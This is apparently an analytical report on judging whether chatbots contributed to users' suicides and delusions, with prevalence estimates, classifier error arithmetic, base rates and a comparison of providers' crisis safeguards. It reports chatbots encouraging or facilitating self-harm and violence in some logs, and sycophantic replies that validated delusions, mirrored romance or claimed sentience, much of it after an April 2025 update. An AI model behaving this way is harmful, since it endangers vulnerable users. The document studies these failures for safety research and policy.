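California's standard jury instructions give a usable definition of a cause. They define a "substantial factor" as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, and it does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so this has to be judged from the order of events, how much the person used the chatbot, what it said, and what other causes were present.

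The order of events is most informative when the record covers the time before the person used a chatbot. Garcia dated her son's decline to the months after he joined Character.AI, whereas OpenAI says that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. Earlier illness is common in these cases, and more than half of the first-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis. Few accounts from relatives and others mentioned one, probably because their form did not ask about diagnoses. Earlier illness makes it less likely that the chatbot started the problem, but a chatbot can still make the illness worse.

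Heavy use is harder to interpret because it can be a symptom as well as a cause. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 42 of 185 accounts. They defined it as use that filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours. Knowing when use increased helps more than knowing the total. The chatbot is a more plausible cause if use increased while the person was still sleeping and working normally than if the sleeplessness came first.

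Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed someone look at what happens when the patient stops taking it and starts again. The same test is possible with chatbots, but it rarely gives a clear result. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital with medication. She relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication, restarting prescription stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Any of these could have caused the relapse.

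Practical help with a suicide plan is much stronger evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death than clumsy sympathy is, and a message sent an hour before the death is much stronger evidence than one sent a year before. It also matters whether the chatbot introduced an idea or echoed it. The family of the 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical themes unprompted. His father counts 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The count does not show who used the words first, but the transcript would.

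Relatives often cannot say from memory what part a chatbot played. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 20 of the 95 first-hand accounts described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with one of the 90 written by someone else. The people writing about themselves had seen the messages, but most of the others probably had not, so an investigator can conclude very little from a relative's silence about them.

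Other causes need the same scrutiny as the chatbot. Illness, alcohol, drugs, lack of sleep, bereavement and conflict at home can each contribute, and several usually occur together. Families may not know about some of these causes or may prefer not to discuss them, while a company defending a lawsuit has a strong incentive to look for them. A good record lists each cause, the evidence for it and who supplied that evidence.

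For groups of people, epidemiologists can estimate what would have happened otherwise. Let R be the death rate among chatbot users divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who do not use chatbots. Then:

share of users' deaths due to chatbots = (R − 1) / R

If users died at 1.5 times the expected rate, a third of their deaths would be due to chatbots. The rate would have to be more than twice the expected rate before a chatbot was more likely than not to have played a part in a typical death. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for any chatbot, and doing so would be difficult because people who turn to chatbots in distress differ from those who do not.

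R also measures only the net effect. If chatbots led to five deaths and prevented five others, R would be 1 and the harm calculated from the formula would be zero.

### People who credit a chatbot with helping them

Some people say a chatbot got them through a crisis. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Three per cent of them, about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

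That is a larger group than the deaths in most published lists, but the two numbers are not comparable. The survey could reach only people who were alive and willing to discuss an app they used, while lawsuits come almost entirely from cases that ended badly. A claim of rescue also raises the same questions as a claim of harm, including whether the crisis would have passed anyway, and without a transcript it is only an allegation. The Danish study of psychiatric records is fairer in one respect, because the researchers looked for benefit and harm in the same notes. The two groups were similar in size.

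### What the chatbots wrote in 19 users' logs

The study by Moore and colleagues is the closest look so far at complete conversations from people who say a chatbot harmed them. The team recruited participants from September 2025 to January 2026 through an online survey advertised publicly, on social media and by word of mouth. It also received logs from the Human Line Project, so Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts may include some of the same people. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard for software to read or showed no sign of delusions.

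Members of the team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels for things that users and chatbots wrote, then later reduced these to 28. One label marks messages in which the chatbot discourages self-harm. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each label fit each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 was enough for most labels, but the team required 9 for labels concerning harm, to reduce false alarms.

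To check the software, human raters labelled 560 examples without seeing its answers. The software matched their majority view 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 the raters reached among themselves. The software looks less accurate on messages picked at random, where people agreed with only 39% of the labels it applied. The study's totals for common behaviours may therefore be too high.

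The researchers checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two of them read every one that the software had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. They did not review the chatbots' replies this way, so the replies keep the software's labels. A reply could receive more than one label, so the percentages overlap.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
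|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicide, referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 17% or 33.3% |

The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%, and the lower one may be a mistake. The chart that shows 33.3% also gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, so the 17% may be that number attached to the wrong behaviour. Anyone quoting either figure should give both.

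Chatbots encouraged self-harm in 9.9% of 69 cases, or about seven messages. If the cases were unrelated, chance alone would leave a plausible range of roughly 5% to 19%. The true uncertainty is wider because one person in a long crisis can send many of the messages.

The logs also give some evidence of chatbots following users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, but this does not show that romance kept people talking, since people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write such messages and to continue.

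The study had no comparison group of similar users who came to no harm, so nobody can tell which of these behaviours are specific to harmful conversations and which are common in chatbot conversations generally. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of their labels would also fit conversations without delusions. The study is useful for attribution because it shows what chatbots wrote to people who were later harmed, including failures that would be hard to defend whatever else was going on in those people's lives.

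### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Another argument for a causal role is based on timing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Earlier that month, it had also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations.

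Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms reported to the Human Line Project began between April and September 2025, though only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date. They mention the update and the memory feature as possible reasons, but note that the pattern may merely reflect growing use.

The update alone is a poor explanation for the cluster, which spans months, because it was in use for only a few days. It also can't explain the best-known deaths. Raine died two weeks before its release, and Setzer had died more than a year earlier after using a different company's chatbot. GPT-4o itself and the memory feature are better candidates, because GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025 and the memory feature stayed in place.

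Growth in users explains part of the pattern. In a memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for several families put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025, over 200 million more than in March. If the risk per user had stayed the same, that increase of around 40% should have raised new cases per month by about as much. Cases should then have kept rising, because weekly users had reached 900 million by February 2026. Instead, reports became less frequent, which fits a change in the product better than growth alone.

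But the way the reports were collected could produce the same pattern. The Human Line Project's form opened on 7 August 2025, during a summer of prominent news stories about chatbots and delusions. People whose troubles began in spring or summer had time to recognise them and had just read about similar cases. Symptoms had typically lasted four months, so many people who fell ill in late 2025 may not have reported it by 2 February 2026, when the researchers' data end.

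There are too few accounts from users of other chatbots to test whether a change to ChatGPT was the main reason its users' problems clustered in mid-2025. If other chatbots' users had a similar cluster, that change could not be the main reason. Of the 185 accounts, 126 involve ChatGPT, 15 Character.AI, eight Gemini and seven Claude, and fewer than half of the 185 are dated. ChatGPT's 68% share is not in itself a sign of greater danger, because about 72% of chatbot users had used it, according to a March 2025 report cited in the families' memorandum.

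In Moore and colleagues' study, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5, but GPT-4o had been available for much longer. The team had too little data to say whether the two models behaved differently, but found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content.

OpenAI could test the argument with data that outsiders lack. If the update had a rapid effect, the share of active users showing signs of delusion or mania should have risen after its release on 25 April and fallen after its withdrawal on 28 April. The memory feature reached American users before European ones, so if it made matters worse, these signs should have increased first in the United States.

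## Estimating how many users are at risk

That test depends on knowing what share of users show signs of delusion or mania in a given week. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement included such estimates, known as prevalence estimates.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users, and the share of messages, that show each of three warning signs. The last column of the table converts the shares of users into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

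| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of users flagged for suicide risk covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI qualifies all three shares of users with a word such as "possible" or "potential", but other accounts tend to omit these words. For example, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes the 0.15% as users who "express suicidal intent".

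Adding up the last column gives 2.96 million people, which is too many because the categories overlap. If the percentages are right, between 1.2 million and 2.96 million people show at least one sign. The announcement does not give the size of the overlap, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, twice the number implied by OpenAI's percentage. The most likely explanation is that someone added the suicide and attachment figures together.

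If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are different people each week. Only the company can work out the actual figure, by following accounts over time.

The number of ChatGPT users has also grown. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put it at more than one billion a week in September 2026. If the earlier percentages still held, at least 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But those percentages were almost a year old by then, and OpenAI had since replaced the models behind ChatGPT.

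### Why rare signs are hard to measure

Providers rely on classifiers because no company can have staff read hundreds of millions of people's conversations. A classifier can miss true cases, which lowers its recall (the share of true cases that it flags). It can also flag people who are not at risk, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged cases that are true).

In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier correctly flags 90% of them, or 1,350 people, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 998,500, or about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 2,350 people flagged, 57% are true cases. If the provider published the flagged share as its estimate, it would report 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

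The table shows the effect of changing only the false-alarm rate. Every row has 1,500 true cases, and the classifier finds 1,350 of them.

| Other users wrongly flagged | People flagged | Reported share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,450 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 0.05% | 1,850 | 0.18% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 2,350 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 6,340 | 0.63% | 21% |
| 1% | 11,340 | 1.13% | 12% |

The reported share rises almost eightfold even though nobody's condition has changed. In the last row, the classifier correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not at risk, but about seven in eight of the people it flags are not at risk. The estimate in the first row is close to the true share partly by luck, because 150 missed cases and 100 false alarms nearly cancel out.

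Real classifiers can make far more errors than this. A study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, used a language model to find mental health content in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On 370 conversations labelled by people, the classifier found 87% of those with mental health content and wrongly flagged 5% of those without it. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that were true cases, was 67%, which implies that about a tenth of the 370 were true cases. If the same error rates applied to a sign with a true rate of 0.15%, precision would fall to about 2.5% and the reported rate would be 5%.

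Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the reported share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If OpenAI's 0.15% were the uncorrected share of users flagged, and recall were 90%, the true number would be about 1.24 million people with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but about 445,000 with a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall, and that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly. But in its announcement it gives neither precision nor recall, and does not say whether it corrected for errors.

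Precision is fairly easy to measure, because staff can read a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 2,350 flags, the classifier misses 150 people among the more than 997,000 it does not flag, so a reviewer would have to check about 6,650 of those users to expect to find one person it missed. It is reasonable to ask a provider for at least the flagged share and the precision, because their product is a lower bound on the true share.

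Errors also build up when a classifier scores messages but the provider counts users. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01% per message and the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1% chance of a false flag. Even if the true risk is the same, heavy users will therefore be flagged more often than light users, and a chatbot whose users send more messages will appear to have a larger share of users at risk.

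### Estimates for other chatbots

Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Anthropic says that a classifier in Claude triggers a banner with crisis resources, but does not say how often. That number would not directly measure how many users are at risk, because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

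The 0.076% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because it describes what the chatbot wrote and can include users with no sign of illness. It is also a share of conversations, so one person can count many times. The overall rate depends on what people use the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had low rates of moderate or severe problems, while conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a rate of about 8%. A chatbot that people use mainly for coding will therefore have a lower overall rate than one they use mainly for personal advice, even if it responds no better to troubled users.

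Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors by the classifiers. The screening model dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. The headline figures depend on that distinction.

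Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups ask their own questions about how people use Claude. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations, but none set out to count users in crisis. Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Small changes in wording could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the originals to check. Some questions that worked on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

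A question is especially likely to exaggerate harm if it requires a language model to name a problem in every conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will respond to such a question by naming a problem, however trivial. Anyone who uses a language model to search chat logs for harm should therefore allow the answer "nothing notable".

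Mengesha and colleagues tried to cover all chatbots by assuming that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's. They estimated that weekly American users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% to these estimates gave about 12 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Strictly, these are user-weeks, because each person counts once for every week in which they discuss either subject, however many times they do so that week.

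They then estimated how many of the 12 million contained a bad reply, using failure rates from OpenAI's tests that ranged from about 60% for older models to 8% for the newest. This step is harder to defend because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to provoke failures, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The resulting figure of 4 million bad replies is therefore probably much too high.

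Estimates vary even more for broader questions. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports that put the share of AI users who use it for this purpose anywhere from 3% to 70%. They estimate 27%, but caution that the types of source and their definitions vary too much for a precise answer.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. OpenAI's first report on teenagers found that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters. Safeguards are most likely to weaken in long conversations, so although long use is not a warning sign in itself, data on distress in this group would be more useful than the average for all teenagers.

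### Deaths to expect without any effect

Among hundreds of millions of people, some will die by suicide whatever products they use. The base rate is how often an event happens in a population whether or not it uses chatbots. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. For 800 million people, that means:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

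If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the global average rate, nearly 1,400 would die that way each week. This estimate is rough because suicide rates vary by age, sex and country, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. But tens of thousands of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in the last week of their lives, and some would have told it how they felt.

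A list of deaths therefore can't show whether more chatbot users die than would be expected. The volunteer list gave 12 deaths under the strict rule and 41 under the loose one, spread over several years and several chatbots. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, 720 more people would die each year, far more than either total, yet national statistics would barely change. A 1% decrease would save 720 people a year, none of whom would appear on a list. A list can still document individual cases in which a transcript shows that the chatbot contributed to the death.

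A small percentage of users with warning signs also does not show that a chatbot is safe. Suppose ChatGPT's replies led to one death for every 100,000 people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With 1.2 million such people, 12 would die each week, or about 620 a year. The 0.15% that OpenAI reports would be the same with or without those deaths. The percentage could even fall for a bad reason, such as people in crisis no longer confiding in a chatbot that kept ending the conversation.

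### Studies that could detect an excess

To detect an excess, researchers would have to compare deaths among users with deaths among similar people who do not use chatbots. Because suicide is rare, the groups would have to be very large. Let R again be the death rate among users divided by the rate among similar non-users. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of deaths a study should expect among non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

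deaths among non-users = 7.85 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

To detect a doubling of suicide risk among chatbot users, a study would need a comparison group large enough to expect about 24 suicides. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that means following about 260,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 50% increase would take about 870,000 people in each group, and a 10% increase about 18 million. A study of suicide attempts that lead to hospital treatment could be smaller, because these attempts are more common than deaths.

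Researchers could realistically assemble groups of that size only by linking records. A trusted intermediary could match chatbot accounts to hospital records and death registers and give researchers the results without names. Countries with national health registers, such as Denmark, would be good places to start. Anthropic's research tool can't currently do this, because each study draws a new random sample and Anthropic does not support studies that follow users over time.

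People may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress, so linked records alone would not show whether chatbot use increases the risk of suicide. Comparing users who showed the same warning signs but talked to different models would help. Researchers could also check whether each person used a chatbot more in the days before a suicide attempt than in earlier weeks. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a long-standing diagnosis, but not the effect of a sudden crisis, such as a bereavement, which could increase both chatbot use and the risk of suicide.

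A sudden change to a model, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, offers a better comparison. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. At the usual suicide rate, around 370 of them would be expected to die by suicide in the three days before OpenAI began withdrawing the update, and chance could easily move that number by 40 in either direction. Even if researchers could link every death to an account, they could detect only a rise of more than about 10%.

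Warning signs are common enough that counting them could reveal smaller changes. At 0.07%, about 350,000 of those users would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. It is doubtful that anyone counted them at the time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI missed the scale of disturbing conversations because it was not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress. If that was still true in April 2025, the company would now have to run a classifier over whatever chats it has kept to get a count. It should use the same classifier for the weeks before and after the update, because OpenAI warns that figures may be hard to compare when its methods change.

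A rise after an update can also have other causes. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had submitted as feedback and found that moderate or severe problems became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released two new models. They do not attribute the increase to the models, because the kind of people who send feedback may also have changed.

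Random assignment would remove that doubt. A provider could give a new model or safeguard to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. The halves would differ only in the version they used, so any difference in warning signs or hospital visits too large to be chance would be due to the change. Giving people a version that the provider expects to harm them would be unethical, but gradually releasing one it believes to be safer allows the same comparison. Such an experiment can show which version is safer, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

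## What each provider does when a user is in danger

The safeguards such experiments could compare work in sequence. The provider detects that a user may be in danger, the model replies, and someone decides whether to involve another person. A failure at an early step usually prevents the later ones from working, because a conversation that nobody flags never reaches a reviewer or a relative.

Saltz and Leibowicz's primer for the Partnership on AI is the starting point for comparing providers. It sets out the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as of February 2026, but has no entry for Character.AI. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* also draws on what company representatives said at a workshop in March. Both rely heavily on companies' own accounts of their practices, which outsiders have rarely checked.

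### Detection

Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans active conversations for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists a wider set of tools (classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists) and describes efforts to recognise danger that becomes clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. Google filters messages that its software rates as likely to concern self-harm.

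Meta's entry in the primer is mostly about Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta gives to developers who build on its Llama models. Those developers decide whether to switch it on. The entry therefore has little information about Meta AI, Meta's own public chatbot. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention self-harm.

Scanning one message at a time intrudes least on privacy, but it works best when the user is explicit. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other signs of mental illness in teenagers. Looking across many conversations should catch more, but it also means that the provider analyses a record of the user's mental health. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbot users lack protections equivalent to those American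 law gives patients.

Even a classifier that caught every mention of suicide could not identify who will die. The best predictors are past suicide attempts and self-injury, and most chatbots have no access to that history. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most people a safeguard reaches would therefore have survived without it, which matters a great deal if the safeguard is a police visit, though hardly at all if it is a helpline number.

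### The model's reply

Providers differ on whether the chatbot should keep talking. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's policy, when a message very probably concerns suicide or self-harm, Gemini directs the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to stay in the conversation when a user is in danger. In a sample reply that OpenAI published in October 2025, ChatGPT tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal their thoughts. It then guides them through a grounding exercise of naming things they can see, touch and hear. It also suggests people they could contact, and ends by asking what frightens them most. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion while pointing the user towards human help, and it publishes the system prompt containing part of this guidance.

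In a hard stop, the chatbot abruptly ends the conversation with a helpline number. The main advantage is that it cannot write anything harmful later in the conversation, when safeguards tend to be weaker. Hard stops disadvantage people who have nobody else to talk to. More than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and according to Saltz and Leibowicz, users find hard stops dismissive. A phone number also offers much less support than a safety plan, the written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician draws up with a patient.

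If the chatbot continues the conversation, it can find out how serious the danger is. Some suicide prevention programmes train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask a person about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. One expert Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could play a similar role.

A gatekeeper has to ask questions, however. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares how ChatGPT replied to teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026. Before the launch, almost every reply to a message that called for crisis help contained a question. Afterwards, 13% did, although replies still often invited the teenager to keep talking. Inviting more conversation without asking questions keeps the risks of a long conversation but loses much of the benefit.

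Stated policies can also be simpler than what chatbots do. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a February 2026 exchange in which Gemini answered a message about self-harm at length and suggested ways to relieve distress without injury, much as ChatGPT did. Describing Google's policy as a hard stop would be incomplete without that example.

Staying in the conversation while refusing to give dangerous information seems the better default, because the user still has someone or something to respond to and can still be referred to help. But the case for it rests mainly on human clinicians' work with patients. The Partnership on AI lists applying such guidance to chatbots and measuring the outcomes that matter among the field's unsolved problems.

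### Crisis referral

Most of the six providers refer users to a helpline, but the referral can appear in different places. On Claude.ai, a banner outside the model's reply lets the user chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find local services. The listings come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. ChatGPT shows a similar box, and OpenAI also trains the model to mention helplines in its replies. Grok also gives crisis resources, but Saltz and Leibowicz cite a report that it does so inconsistently.

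A classifier triggers the banner, so the banner can appear even if the model fails to mention a helpline after hundreds of messages. Claude's classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner repeatedly. One unnecessary banner does little harm, but people who see many may stop reading them. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit disorder that clinicians judged did not need them. But it named a crisis hotline in only 23% of replies to messages that did need crisis help, down from 33% before the August launch.

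Clinicians distinguish between giving someone a phone number and making a "warm handoff", in which they connect the person directly to the next source of help and pass on what they know. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As of February 2026, they knew of no provider among the six that connected suicidal users directly to human support.

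Such a service would need enough trained staff to answer at any hour and in many languages. It would also need users' consent, since some people prefer talking to an AI and others avoid helplines for fear of being taken to hospital against their will. A provider could start by offering the connection and letting the user decide.

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their referral features, neither reported what share of people contact a helpline after seeing its number. That share would measure referrals better than the number of banners shown, although it would not show whether the call helped.

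### Transfer to another model

Providers often offer several models, and the older ones may handle a crisis worse. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. This protects people who have chosen an older model without taking it away from everyone else.

The drawback of switching models is that the chatbot's manner may change just when the user is most distressed. A user who is attached to the old model may feel rejected. The new model also has to continue a conversation that may already have gone wrong, and how well it does so depends greatly on the model. Anthropic tested a similar situation by having newer Claude models continue real conversations begun by older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 73%.

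OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of improvement do not separate the effect of these transfers from that of retraining its main model, so it is unclear how much the transfers contribute.

### Human review

Classifiers often cannot distinguish a plan from a story, so trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged conversations. According to the company, they look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a fuller investigation.

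Human review means that a stranger may read some of the most private things a person has written. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and requires them to keep what they read confidential, but many users did not expect anyone to read their chats. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when the company disclosed in August 2025 that staff reviewed threats against others and could report them to the police.

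In its December 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic says it shows a banner when a classifier detects suicidal thoughts, and it mentions review only for users who may be under 18. This is better for privacy, but it means nobody can notice if a user ignores the banner.

Reviewing every suicidal conversation would take a large workforce. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 1.5 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each user would take 125,000 hours a week, the full working week of more than 3,000 people. OpenAI says a small team reviews possible alerts to adults' chosen contacts, which is feasible only because few cases reach that team.

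### Alerts to family and friends

Since September 2025, parents and teenagers have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. If OpenAI's software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert does not include the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extended the alerts, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to eating disorders.

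OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes the company's argument that alerting a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent. A parent can stay with the child and find a doctor, but may also be part of the danger. One of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests lives with an abusive father, who could receive an alert about her.

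The alerts did not work reliably in those tests. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts. Testers then discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for a few minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. Separate tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. The two sent before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two sent after the launch came within an hour. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to know how urgently to act.

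Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI said instead that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Some of the new test accounts had been linked for less time than that. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert, but Common Sense Media does not say how many. The tests show that an explicit first disclosure can fail to trigger an alert, but not how often that happens.

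Alerts also reach only families who link their accounts. Common Sense Media warns in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people do not understand or adopt them.

OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults in February, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and launched it in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that does not quote the chat.

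This respects privacy more than an alert that the user never agreed to, and it draws on good evidence that social connection protects people from suicide. But it works only for people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that neither its reporter nor several other users had been told about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account was not told either, and ChatGPT's voice mode, where the feature does not work, first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

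Clinicians interviewed by NPR disagreed. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said people in its support groups had asked for such an option. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to sign up if they already saw themselves as a burden on others. Both could be right, because the people in Whiteside's groups had already told someone about their suicidal thoughts.

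The feature covers only self-harm. If Ruth, the invented accountant, had nominated her sister, the sister might have received an alert in the second week, when Ruth wrote that she planned to end her life. Her sister would not have received one in the fifth week, when Ruth was manic and had resigned from her job.

### Police and emergency services

OpenAI has separate rules for people who may harm themselves and people who may harm others. In August 2025, it said that it might report imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) gives privacy as the reason. Teenagers may be an exception. According to CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*, OpenAI said it might alert parents, or in rare cases the police, if a user under 18 was in acute distress.

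In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company among the six that referred suicidal users to the police. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI describes referring users to the police only for threats to others. For people at risk of suicide, it describes helplines, professional help and contact with family. Its rule for suicidal adults therefore appears unchanged since August 2025.

Some helplines send police or an ambulance without the person's consent when they judge the danger to be imminent, a practice crisis workers call "active rescue". This could save someone who is alone and has already begun an attempt. But police visits can turn violent, especially for people from minority groups, and fear of forced hospital treatment leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts. If chatbots routinely called the police, many users might stop confiding in them. Contacting emergency services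 only when a user says an attempt is under way would avoid most of these problems, but the provider would still need to know where the user was.

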